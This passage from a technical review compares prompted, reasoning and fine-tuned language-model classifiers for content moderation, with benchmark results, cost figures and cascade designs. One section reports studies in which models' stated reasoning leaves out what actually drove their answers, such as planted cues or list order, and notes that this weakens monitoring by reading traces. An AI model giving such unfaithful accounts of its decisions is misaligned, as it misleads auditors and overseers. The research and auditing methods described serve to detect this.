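| Safety, prompted QwQ-32B, without | – | 31.7 | 52.2 | 59.1 |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B, with reasoning | – | 35.4 | 53.0 | 60.5 |
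| Hallucination, Lynx-8B, without | – | 46.5 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Hallucination, prompted QwQ-32B, with reasoning | – | 39.2 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Hallucination, prompted QwQ-32B, without | – | 51.8 | 61.6 | 65.6 |

At a limit of 1%, reasoning lowered recall in all four comparisons. On safety, recall was still lower with reasoning at a limit of 5%. On hallucinations, recall with reasoning caught up at 3% with QwQ-32B and at 5% with Lynx-8B. Detecting hallucinations involves checking an answer against a reference text, which takes several steps, so reasoning can help more there.

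CovidQA, one of the hallucination datasets, is an exception. With false alarms limited to 1%, QwQ-32B's recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at the usual cut-off, so the researchers had few false alarms to remove to meet the limit.

Na reports a similar gap. At a 1% limit, a safety classifier trained to reason had a recall of 10.1%, compared with 44.8% for a fine-tuned encoder that only outputs labels. The two are different kinds of network, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Na also trained the same small Llama model with and without reasoning traces, and the F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.35 and 81.42.

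### How confidence climbs

To find the source of the overconfidence, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after every token and read off the label probabilities. In one example, prompted Llama-3-8B initially gave a safe request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but by the end of the trace it gave 99%.

The average probability also rose across all the harmless texts that the models flagged. Some of this rise comes from the selection, because a text counts as a false alarm only if its final probability is high. The distribution of scores over all texts is better evidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas without it many were between 0.3 and 0.7, including scores for texts that the model got wrong.

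Step-by-step reasoning can reduce recall when it stops a model from scoring real threats above quoted ones. Extreme scores alone wouldn't do this, because a cut-off can still separate the texts if their order is preserved. Suppose a model without reasoning gives real threats scores of about 0.85 and quoted threats about 0.65, so a cut-off of 0.75 separates them. If the same model first writes a reasoning trace that mistakes a quotation for a threat, both kinds of message may score 0.99, and any cut-off that removes the quotations also removes the threats. This is probably because the final probability now mostly reflects how well the label follows from the trace, and even a mistaken trace can lead clearly to one label.

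Reasoning can reduce the number of false alarms and still make the remaining ones harder to remove. On the safety texts, prompted Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added only 63 new ones. But when false alarms were limited to 1%, recall was slightly lower with reasoning (29.5%) than without it (31.8%).

### A million messages

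Suppose again that a platform receives a million messages, of which 1,000 break its rules. A false-positive rate of 15.3% on the other 999,000 gives about 153,000 false alarms, while a rate of 0.1% gives about 1,000. The table applies the fine-tuned safety model's results to this platform.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, usual cut-off | 769 | 152,847 | 0.5% |
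| With reasoning, 1% limit | 138 | 9,990 | 1.4% |
| Without reasoning, 1% limit | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |
| With reasoning, 0.1% limit | 37 | 999 | 3.6% |
| Without reasoning, 0.1% limit | 198 | 999 | 16.5% |

At the usual cut-off, human moderators would read about 200 flagged messages for each real violation. With the 0.1% limit and no reasoning, they would read about six, but the classifier would miss 802 of the 1,000 violations. Ordinary forum traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because it contains fewer harmless messages that look harmful than safety test sets do.

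### Partial remedies

Chegini and colleagues told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% limit. The models still generally did better without reasoning.

On CovidQA, averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. On the other hallucination datasets, the average roughly matched the better mode. On safety, however, averaging gave Qwen2.5-32B a recall of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Developers therefore need to compare reasoning, no reasoning and the average on their own labelled texts.

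Stated confidence again did worse than token probabilities. On several safety datasets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a recall of zero when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so too many harmless texts share the highest score to stay within that limit.

### When longer reasoning spoils a correct answer

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's answers with and without reasoning on 6,828 multiple-choice science questions. Reasoning corrected a wrong answer from Qwen3-8B on 10.91% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.05%. For Hunyuan-7B, the figures were 20.45% and 7.50%. Reasoning raised both models' overall accuracy, but Hunyuan-7B lost about one in nine of the answers it had got right without it.

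The benefit shrank when the prompt contained false information. With two misleading statements, reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 9.9, and it lowered Hunyuan's by 1.1. Some of these questions closely resemble classification. One asks which figure of speech a text uses, and a misleading statement defines a paradox as an exaggeration. The researchers counted reliance on this definition as an error, but a forum's moderators would want a model to follow their definition even if it differed from the dictionary's. The misleading statements may therefore have lowered accuracy more with reasoning partly because the models made more use of the prompt.

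Character-level tasks have the same form as classification, although an ordinary program can solve them exactly. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise palindromes, strings that read the same backwards. With no examples in the prompt, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. In that setting, reasoning made the model less likely to answer yes. It recognised 77% of the palindromes, compared with 91% without reasoning, but made no errors on the other strings. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without reasoning.

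Theory-of-mind tests measure whether a model can work out what the characters in a story believe. The task is further from ordinary classification, but moderators also have to judge what a writer intends or knows. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) used three such tests in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. The hardest, HiToM, has questions like "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the ball is?", with up to four levels of belief. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on HiToM at the lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at the highest.

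Some reasoning improved scores. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its HiToM score from 0.665 to 0.723. On the broader ToMBench, the reasoning models beat the non-reasoning ones in every pairing. Qwen3-8B scored 0.558 on HiToM without reasoning, 0.481 with it, and 0.706 when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens.

Part of the damage may come from the test's settings. Where they could, the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. The limit may have cut off some of these responses, which would also help explain why stopping the reasoning early raised scores.

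Commonsense puzzles resemble classification least, because the model writes a free-form answer. In *BrainBench*, a set of 100 such puzzles, Tang (2026) found that reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.3 points overall. Accuracy rose by 26.7 points on questions about social intent, but fell by 26.7 points on simple physics and 13.3 on negation and exceptions. The last category matters for policies with exception clauses, but each category has only five questions, so the 13.3-point drop amounts to less than one question.

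These experiments suggest that reasoning usually corrects more answers than it spoils when a task needs several steps, but that more reasoning is not always better. A developer can find the right amount only by testing different settings on labelled texts.

### Do the stated reasons cause the decision?

Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard return their reasoning along with each decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns against assuming that this reasoning shows how the model decided. It calls an explanation faithful only if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. Roughly, the stated reasons must have affected the answer, and the explanation must not leave out other important causes.

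*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an explanation that fails this test. The researchers asked a model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb* from the original list, and its trace credited the show's popularity. With the show first on the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses, but with the show last, it did so in only 4 of 30. The show was equally popular in both cases, so its position was the more important cause. The order of the labels in a prompt could similarly influence a classifier without its trace mentioning it.

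In earlier experiments, researchers planted such cues deliberately. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which they attributed an answer to an authority figure or arranged the labels in a pattern. The cue influenced the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. Exact rates of unfaithfulness are uncertain, because three scoring methods gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) explains that a keyword search counts any mention of the cue as faithful, even though a trace can mention a cue without identifying it as an influence on the answer.

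Changing a reasoning trace is a direct way to test whether it affects the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, inserted an error into one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer on 3.9% of school mathematics problems, 22.3% of multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% of a set of harder reasoning problems. On the mathematics problems, the model usually continued as if the error weren't there.

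The effect depended mostly on how hard the task was for the model. Across the multiple-choice exam subjects, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 53.7%. This makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its traces. An error in a trace may have no effect on the answer in easy cases, but it is more likely to produce a wrong decision in hard ones, where the trace matters more.

Experiments that disrupt a model's reasoning trace can overstate how much its answer depends on the reasoning if any disruption changes the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, and controlled for this problem by comparing partial reasoning with meaningless filler. With this control, much of the apparent dependence on reasoning disappeared, but a small, statistically reliable effect remained.

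Na measured the effect differently, by having a safety classifier write several traces for each text. The majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of texts. Na concludes that the trace mostly justifies a decision the model has already made. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also occur if traces do affect the verdict and usually lead to the same one because the text is clear. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) similarly report in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that models usually confirm an answer when they re-examine it.

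### Auditing a classifier by its explanations

A reasoning trace can omit the real cause of a decision, so auditors need to test whether it is accurate. *Position* (2026) describes one method, in which auditors change the factors identified as decisive in the trace and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies.

Suppose the forum's classifier flags "I know where you live, Sam" and its trace gives the use of a real name as the main reason. The moderators can test this by deleting the name and running the message 30 times. If the model still flags it every time, the name was not decisive. A single run could mislead them because a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

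They also need to change things that the trace doesn't mention, such as the order of the labels or the group a message refers to. Wang and Song changed the group and found that some models missed more hate against women, which nobody could have learned from a single explanation.

A trace is still useful for reviewing individual decisions. If the model writes that a message threatens a real person, a moderator can check this against the message and the policy, whether or not it was the actual reason for the decision. The trace can also show that the model misread an exception or that the policy doesn't cover the case. But explanations for flagged messages, however convincing, give no information about the threats the model missed. To estimate how many there are, moderators have to label a sample of the messages it let through.

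## Tasks on which trained classifiers still do better

Moderators who have labelled messages to test a prompt could also train a classifier on those messages. Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly found fine-tuned models more accurate than prompted ones on classification benchmarks, although Edwards and Camacho-Collados warned in 2024 that such conclusions depend on the choice of benchmarks. Those results are mainly of historical interest because the prompted models were much weaker than today's. But trained classifiers still lead on many tasks in experiments from 2025 and 2026, especially where the labels follow rules that the prompt leaves out.

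### Replacing the classifiers in 24 papers

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) reports the widest-ranging of these experiments. Šuppa and Kopčan took 24 papers from language-processing conferences held between 2024 and 2026 and replaced each paper's classifier with Jev, the typed decision model. The tasks ranged from spotting false statements to coding reports of faulty medical devices. They kept each paper's test data, label definitions and scoring method. For each task, they wrote one zero-shot question that quoted the paper's definitions, and finalised it before Jev received any test item.

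This gave 46 test sets. The researchers counted Jev as matching a paper's method if it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower. Jev met this standard on 12 of the 46.

| | Test sets | Jev matched or beat the paper's method |
|---|---|---|
| Method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 | 8 |
| Method trained on the paper's labels | 38 | 4 |
| Two possible labels | 6 | 5 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 5 | 0 |

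The eight wins in the first row are weak evidence about trained classifiers, because in at least two of them the paper's method was itself a prompted language model. Of the four wins in the second row, two were against methods trained on very few examples (5-shot and 50-shot). The other two were against fully trained classifiers, on tasks whose label names need little explanation: sorting computer science abstracts into seven fields, and labelling the sentences of medical abstracts as background, methods, results and so on.

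Where Jev fell short, the gap was often wide. The rows of this table use different scoring methods, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Task | Possible labels | Jev | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a scientific abstract | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Field of a computer science abstract | 7 | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| Is this life advice safe? | 2 | 78.4 | 96.5 |
| A tweet's stance on a given target | 3 | 60.7 | 81.2 |
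| Relation between two named things | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 |

On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the paper's score. The 0.5-point rule does not account for chance, so the researchers also ran statistical tests. Jev was significantly better on 8 test sets and significantly worse on 30, and the results on the other 8 were inconclusive.

Other decision models show much the same pattern as Jev. Šuppa and Kopčan sorted the results by whether Jev matched the paper's method, fell between that method and the paper's prompted language model, or did worse than both. Three rival decision models, from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft, were in the same group as Jev on 37 to 41 of the 45 test sets they ran on. None of these models writes out its reasoning, so the study doesn't show how a large reasoning model would do.

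The figure of 12 out of 46 is not an estimate for classification tasks in general. Šuppa and Kopčan chose the 24 papers by hand from over 18,000, including 15 they expected to be hard. All the test data are in English, and they had to rebuild some test sets that the original authors had not released in full.

### Conventions that a prompt leaves out

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. They attributed 18 to annotation conventions that the label names don't state, 4 to very large label sets and 1 to rounded probabilities. The remaining 11 had other or unclear causes.

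One of the 18 is a dataset of implicit hate speech with a category called "Incitement to Violence". Its annotators also used this label for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the name literally and gave the label to 85 posts, while the annotators gave it to 150.

These 34 attributions are judgements. A language model drafted them, and one of the researchers checked them and changed 7. The rule for assigning a convention was also broad, since it required only that a label's meaning depend on the dataset's guidelines.

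A direct test gave modest support to the explanation that missing conventions caused the errors. In another part of the study, a language model had used labelled examples to rewrite Jev's questions, and 20 of the rewritten sets contained sentences that stated a convention, 65 sentences in all. The researchers added these sentences to the original questions, and scores rose on all 11 of the tasks concerned. But the average gain was only 2.5 points, whereas the full rewritten questions, with weights fitted to their answers, added 14.4. Deleting the same sentences from the rewritten questions lowered scores by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant and not clearly different from the effect of deleting other text of the same length.

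So either conventions matter less than the 18 attributions suggest, or a sentence is a poor way to convey them. Results on TB-Dense, one of the datasets, point to the second possibility. The task is to identify the order of two events in a news story, and annotators chose VAGUE unless they were 80% confident that the writer intended a particular order. Jev's original question quoted this rule, yet Jev scored only 54.3. When the researchers kept the question but used 400 labelled examples to correct how readily Jev chose each label, the score rose to 60.0. A rewritten question without the 80% rule reached 62.4 with fitted weights. The original question gave Jev the rule, but the labelled examples showed how annotators applied it in practice.

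### Long lists of labels and rounded probabilities

Jev's score as a percentage of the paper's fell as the number of possible answers grew, from a median of 87% on tasks with at most ten answers to 61% on tasks with a hundred or more. In one cybersecurity task, Jev had to match a passage from a threat report to one of 737 attack techniques. Its first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% for the trained model. Jev had only the techniques' names and descriptions, whereas the trained model had learned from examples how reports describe each technique.

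The number of labels only partly explains the difficulty. Jev did well with 53 scientific subjects, whose names are common in ordinary text, although the trained method it was compared with was one of the two that had few training examples.

Jev's failure on this task comes from rounding its probabilities, not from misunderstanding the labels. A virtual assistant has to work out which of 150 things a user wants. The method keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off, which developers set low enough to keep the correct option for 99% of a labelled sample. The score is the percentage of requests for which only one option remains. Jev rounds to two decimals, so when it is confidently wrong, the correct option gets exactly zero. This happened for 1.8% of the sample, so the cut-off had to drop to zero to meet the 99% requirement. All 150 options then remained for every request, and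 Jev scored 0, although its first choice was right 92.6% of the time. Microsoft's model, which doesn't round to two decimals, scored 84.9.

### What 500 labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan then measured how far a modest number of labels would close the gap. They ran 13 comparisons, each with 500 labelled training examples and a further 376 to 1,000 labelled examples for choosing between versions (validation data). They measured progress as

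gap closed = (new score − zero-shot score) / (paper's score − zero-shot score)

On the life-advice task, Jev scored 78.4 with only a prompt, and the paper's method scored 96.5. Better questions raised Jev's score to 94.1, closing 87% of the gap.

Their search for better questions works as follows:

1. A language model writes several versions of the question, and Jev answers each one for 400 labelled examples.
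2. The program fits a logistic regression to the answers, with Jev's probabilities as features, and scores each question by how well this predicts the labels.
3. The language model receives the four best questions and the eight worst errors, and proposes 20 variants. This repeats for four rounds.
4. The validation data decide between the best questions and combinations of them.

The result uses a model's answers as features and learns from labels how to weigh them, like the hate speech checklist of Girón and colleagues, so it is no longer a purely prompted model. This seems to matter a great deal. On eight of the comparisons, the new search closed 72% of the gap, while an existing search method that judged each question by the label Jev picked closed only 35% to 40%.

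The researchers compared this with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same labels. One used encoders such as RoBERTa. The other used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, then for an input x the adapted layer computes

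h = W₀x + (α / r) BAx

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant. Training changes only A and B, which contain far fewer numbers than W₀ when r is small. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, used r = 32 with Llama 3 8B and trained 1.03% of the model's weights. At r = 32, A and B for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have 262,144 weights in total, 64 times fewer than the matrix's roughly 16.8 million. Šuppa and Kopčan used r = 16.

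| | Cost to build | Median gap closed | Reached the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, correcting label preferences only | $0.04 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev, optimised questions | $1.66 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The difference between 72% and 59% is less meaningful than it looks. Apart from one dataset on which encoder training was unstable, the two methods' scores were equivalent to within two points on average. The 95% interval for the 72% is also wide, from 41% to 97%. The researchers had developed the search using eight of the comparisons, including their test data, which could have inflated that figure. But on five further comparisons, chosen by a fixed rule after the search was final, the median was again 72%.

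LoRA's lead is better supported, although the researchers ran it only once per task. Model size alone can't explain the lead. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to Qwen3.8-27B's answers to the optimised questions, and LoRA scored higher than this in all 13 comparisons, significantly so in 8. A developer with about a thousand labels and a large graphics processor therefore gets the most accurate classifier by fine-tuning a language model, at least for text like the training data.

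### "Unknown" and other residual categories

Some categories are defined only as whatever doesn't fit elsewhere. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) used the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into eight types and "Unknown". The study compared three models fine-tuned on 170,623 labelled events with six prompted models on a sample of 2,000 later events. This table shows F1 for the two fine-tuned encoders and the three prompted commercial models.

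| | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Gemini was as good as the fine-tuned encoders at recognising bombings, which reports usually describe with words such as "bomb" or "exploded". All three commercial models failed almost completely on the "Unknown" category. The prompt reserved this category for descriptions that were "vague or unclear", but did not specify how vague a report had to be. The fine-tuned models had been trained on more than 6,000 examples that the database's coders considered too vague.

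The "Unknown" category accounts for much of the gap between the best prompted model, Gemini, and the best fine-tuned one, ConfliBERT. ConfliBERT's macro F1 was 0.71 and Gemini's was 0.60. Without "Unknown", the figures would be 0.72 and 0.67. Gemini had the highest score on hijackings, though the sample contained only about ten.

Meher describes the prompts as zero-shot, but the published prompt includes five examples, none labelled "Unknown". These may have made the models less likely to choose that label by implying that every report fits a named type. The study didn't test whether adding a few "Unknown" examples would help. The three commercial models are also small or inexpensive models from 2025, so the scores on the other categories probably understate what prompting can now achieve.

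The forum's NO THREAT label is residual too, defined as "anything else". It causes less trouble because the opposite label has a clear definition. A category such as "borderline" or "needs context" would be more like "Unknown", and it would help if the forum's moderators supplied examples.

### Counting words with 10,000 labels

A feature-based classifier can match a large language model if it has enough labelled texts. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) trained Complement Naive Bayes, a variant that estimates each label's word probabilities from the texts of all the other labels. Its features were TF-IDF values for words and word pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the first three datasets, the trained classifiers had about 10,000 labelled texts.

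| | Amazon reviews | AG News topics | 20 Newsgroups | Financial news sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement Naive Bayes | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, zero-shot | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, zero-shot | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 | – |

On the two topic datasets, Naive Bayes matched the 27-billion-weight model at around 10,000 labels. Individual words are strong evidence of a text's topic, so ignoring their order loses little accuracy. Sentiment depends more on how words combine, and on Amazon reviews Naive Bayes did much worse than the larger model with any number of labels tested.

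The parity on news topics may slightly overstate how well Naive Bayes compares with the language model. Its 89.1% was measured on 2,000 articles and the language model's 89.0% on 500. In another experiment in the paper, Naive Bayes scored 85.6% on this dataset and the language model 88.8%, which suggests that Naive Bayes was about three points behind when both classified the same articles.

Amazon reviews have been public for years, so the language models may have memorised some of them. Sada and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a less well-known dataset of financial news that readers had labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes scored 8.7 points higher than the language models. They are right that memorisation can't explain this result, because it would have helped the language models. But the result doesn't show that memorisation explains the models' success on Amazon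 reviews. The researchers didn't measure contamination, and the two tasks differ in their labels. Readers can easily tell whether a customer liked a product, but they need a convention to decide whether a small rise in profits is bullish or neutral. Naive Bayes could learn that convention from labelled examples, which the zero-shot models weren't given.

The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one on three of the four datasets. Sada and colleagues suggest that its training in reasoning makes it write too much on simple topic tasks and leaves it poorly calibrated when there are many labels. They tested neither explanation, which would have required running the model with its reasoning turned off or limited. On 20 Newsgroups, the larger model's weighted F1 was 70.3%, well above its accuracy. This could happen if some of its answers contained no valid label, or if it used a few labels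 far too often. Size is a poor guide to performance, because GLM-5.2, with 744 billion weights, scored 88.2% on AG News and 72.6% on 20 Newsgroups.

Kanatov and colleagues found that classifiers using word counts had a larger advantage on a task with less clear labels, rating reports of software bugs as critical, major, minor or trivial. Six classifiers based on TF-IDF had macro F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.49, while Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.31 and 0.32 with zero-shot prompts. The prompts defined each level, but both models were recorded as answering "minor" for about two thirds of the reports, when only a quarter belonged there. The program may have supplied some of these labels itself, because it recorded "minor" whenever an answer contained no valid label, and nobody kept the raw answers.

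Those two models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better, but the labels limit every classifier here. The people who report bugs choose the severity, and earlier research found that about half of all duplicate reports had conflicting severity labels. Fine-tuning Llama 3 with LoRA raised its score to 0.53, no better than a 125-million-parameter encoder that was 27 times faster.

### Speed, cost and cascades

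Naive Bayes classified an AG News article in 0.03 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Qwen3.6-27B took 13.6 seconds. Part of the difference arose because Qwen wrote out its reasoning and ran on a shared server, so Sada and colleagues also ran a language model with 1.5 billion weights on their own machines. On one machine, Naive Bayes classified 7,979 texts per second and the language model classified 200. On another, Naive Bayes classified 21,587 per second and the language model classified 44.

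The researchers attribute the gap mainly to memory. A language model has to read all its weights to produce each token. At two bytes per weight, 1.48 billion weights take up 2.96 gigabytes, and the first machine's graphics processor can read 936 gigabytes per second. Each token therefore takes at least 3.2 milliseconds when the model handles one text at a time. Handling several texts together lets them share each read of the weights, but in their tests the speed stopped rising at eight texts. The Naive Bayes model fits in the processor's own fast memory.

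Differences in price are often too small to matter. Jev cost a median of 5 cents per 1,000 test items. Meher estimated that classifying 37,709 terrorism reports once would cost $4 to $19 with the three commercial models. Fine-tuning Confli-mBERT cost $5 to $15, and it then classified all those reports on a laptop in under six minutes. Neither figure includes labelling 170,623 events, which would be the largest expense for anyone starting without labelled data.

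A cascade combines the two kinds of classifier. Naive Bayes classifies every text, and a text goes to the language model only if the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold. On Amazon reviews, passing on 43% of the texts gave an accuracy of 97.2%, close to the language model's 97.8%. On AG News, passing on 24% gave 89.6%, compared with 85.6% for Naive Bayes and 88.8% for the language model. At that rate, the cascade would avoid 760,000 calls to the language model per million messages. Its gain in accuracy over the language model is too small to rely on, as it would be four articles in a test of 500. On 20 Newsgroups, where Naive Bayes was already as accurate as the language model, the cascade brought no benefit.

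OpenAI also uses small classifiers to select content for its larger moderation model. Such arrangements can correct only the errors that the first classifier makes with low confidence. The forum's one-word classifier gave "How do I kill a Python process?" a 77% probability of being a threat and "I know which bus your daughter takes" a 73% probability of not being one. With a confidence threshold of 70%, the language model would receive neither message. Shortcuts produce confident errors like these, so moderators should test a cascade on the messages that the first classifier decided itself as well as on those it passed on.

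Šuppa and Kopčan tried a related idea, in which Jev answers only when it is confident and leaves the rest to someone else. On three of the six test sets where this could have raised Jev's accuracy to that of the paper's method, it usually did, with Jev still answering between 41% and 87% of the items. This comparison favours Jev, because the paper's method had to answer the hard items too. On the other three, the cybersecurity tasks with 737 techniques, no confidence threshold was high enough to match the paper's method.

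### Zero-shot models in South Slavic languages

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned encoders with nine zero-shot language models on texts in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. Its results give weaker support for trained classifiers, although one might expect their advantage to be greatest here because the language models have far less pretraining text in the five South Slavic languages than in English. The table gives average ranks among the ten classifiers, where 1 is best.

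| | English | South Slavic | All 14 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.33 | 2.55 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.36 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 4.67 | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.33 | 3.55 | 3.50 |

For the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, seven of the nine language models matched or beat an encoder fine-tuned on 13,000 labelled sentences. For the genre of web pages and the topic of news articles and speeches, the encoders beat most of the language models. The researchers attribute the difference to the labels, because sentiment is a matter of general knowledge, while the genre and topic labels follow specific guidelines. This fits the pattern in Šuppa and Kopčan's study, although the prompts here did include short definitions.

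Language models labelled the training data for both topic encoders, so the topic results are not evidence that human labels are better than prompting. GPT-4o, for example, labelled about 30,000 parliamentary speeches, and an encoder learned to reproduce its decisions. The results do show that a small, fast model can copy much of a large one's skill. However, an encoder trained this way cannot learn a labelling convention that is missing from the language model's labels.

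The method is attractive because the encoder is fast. On parliamentary topics, it took 0.02 seconds per speech, while most language models took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, 30 to 70 times as long. GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. A forum without labelled messages could label a sample with a large model, correct those labels by hand, and train an encoder on them to handle the daily traffic.

### Where the training and test texts came from

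Most of the trained classifiers in these studies had an advantage that they would lose on text from elsewhere.

| Task | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks in the 24 papers | Part of a dataset | Another part of the same dataset |
| Reviews, news topics, newsgroups | Part of a dataset | Another part of the same dataset |
| Bug severity | Reports about Eclipse, a programming tool | Reports from the same collection, 8% of them copies of training reports |
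| Terrorist attacks | Events before 2017 | Events from 2017 onwards in the same database |
| Parliamentary sentiment and topics | Speeches in many languages | Speeches from the same collections |
| Web genre | English and Slovenian pages | English, Slovenian, Croatian and Macedonian pages |

Three of these tests involve some distribution shift, and the trained classifiers performed well despite it. In the terrorism data, the share of events labelled "Unknown" rose from 3.8% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards, yet the fine-tuned encoders still recognised the category far better than the prompted models. The genre encoder did especially well on the South Slavic pages, although it had no labelled examples in Croatian or Macedonian. That test had only 80 pages per language, and the researchers had removed many ambiguous pages.

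The third case is a version of the task on tweets about a given target, in which the training data omits whole subject areas that appear in the test data. The paper's method scored 78.3 on this version, and Jev scored 59.5. The paper's method scored only slightly higher, 81.2, on the version with familiar subjects.

In all three, the time, language or subject changed but the labelling scheme stayed the same, so what a classifier had learned about the annotators' conventions remained useful. When Faraji and colleagues moved classifiers between sets of exam questions, the teachers' labelling habits changed as well, and zero-shot GPT-5 was more accurate. Labelling conventions stay the same when a forum trains a classifier on its own moderators' decisions and uses it on its own new messages, but they change when it takes over a classifier from another forum, even if the two forums discuss the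 same things.
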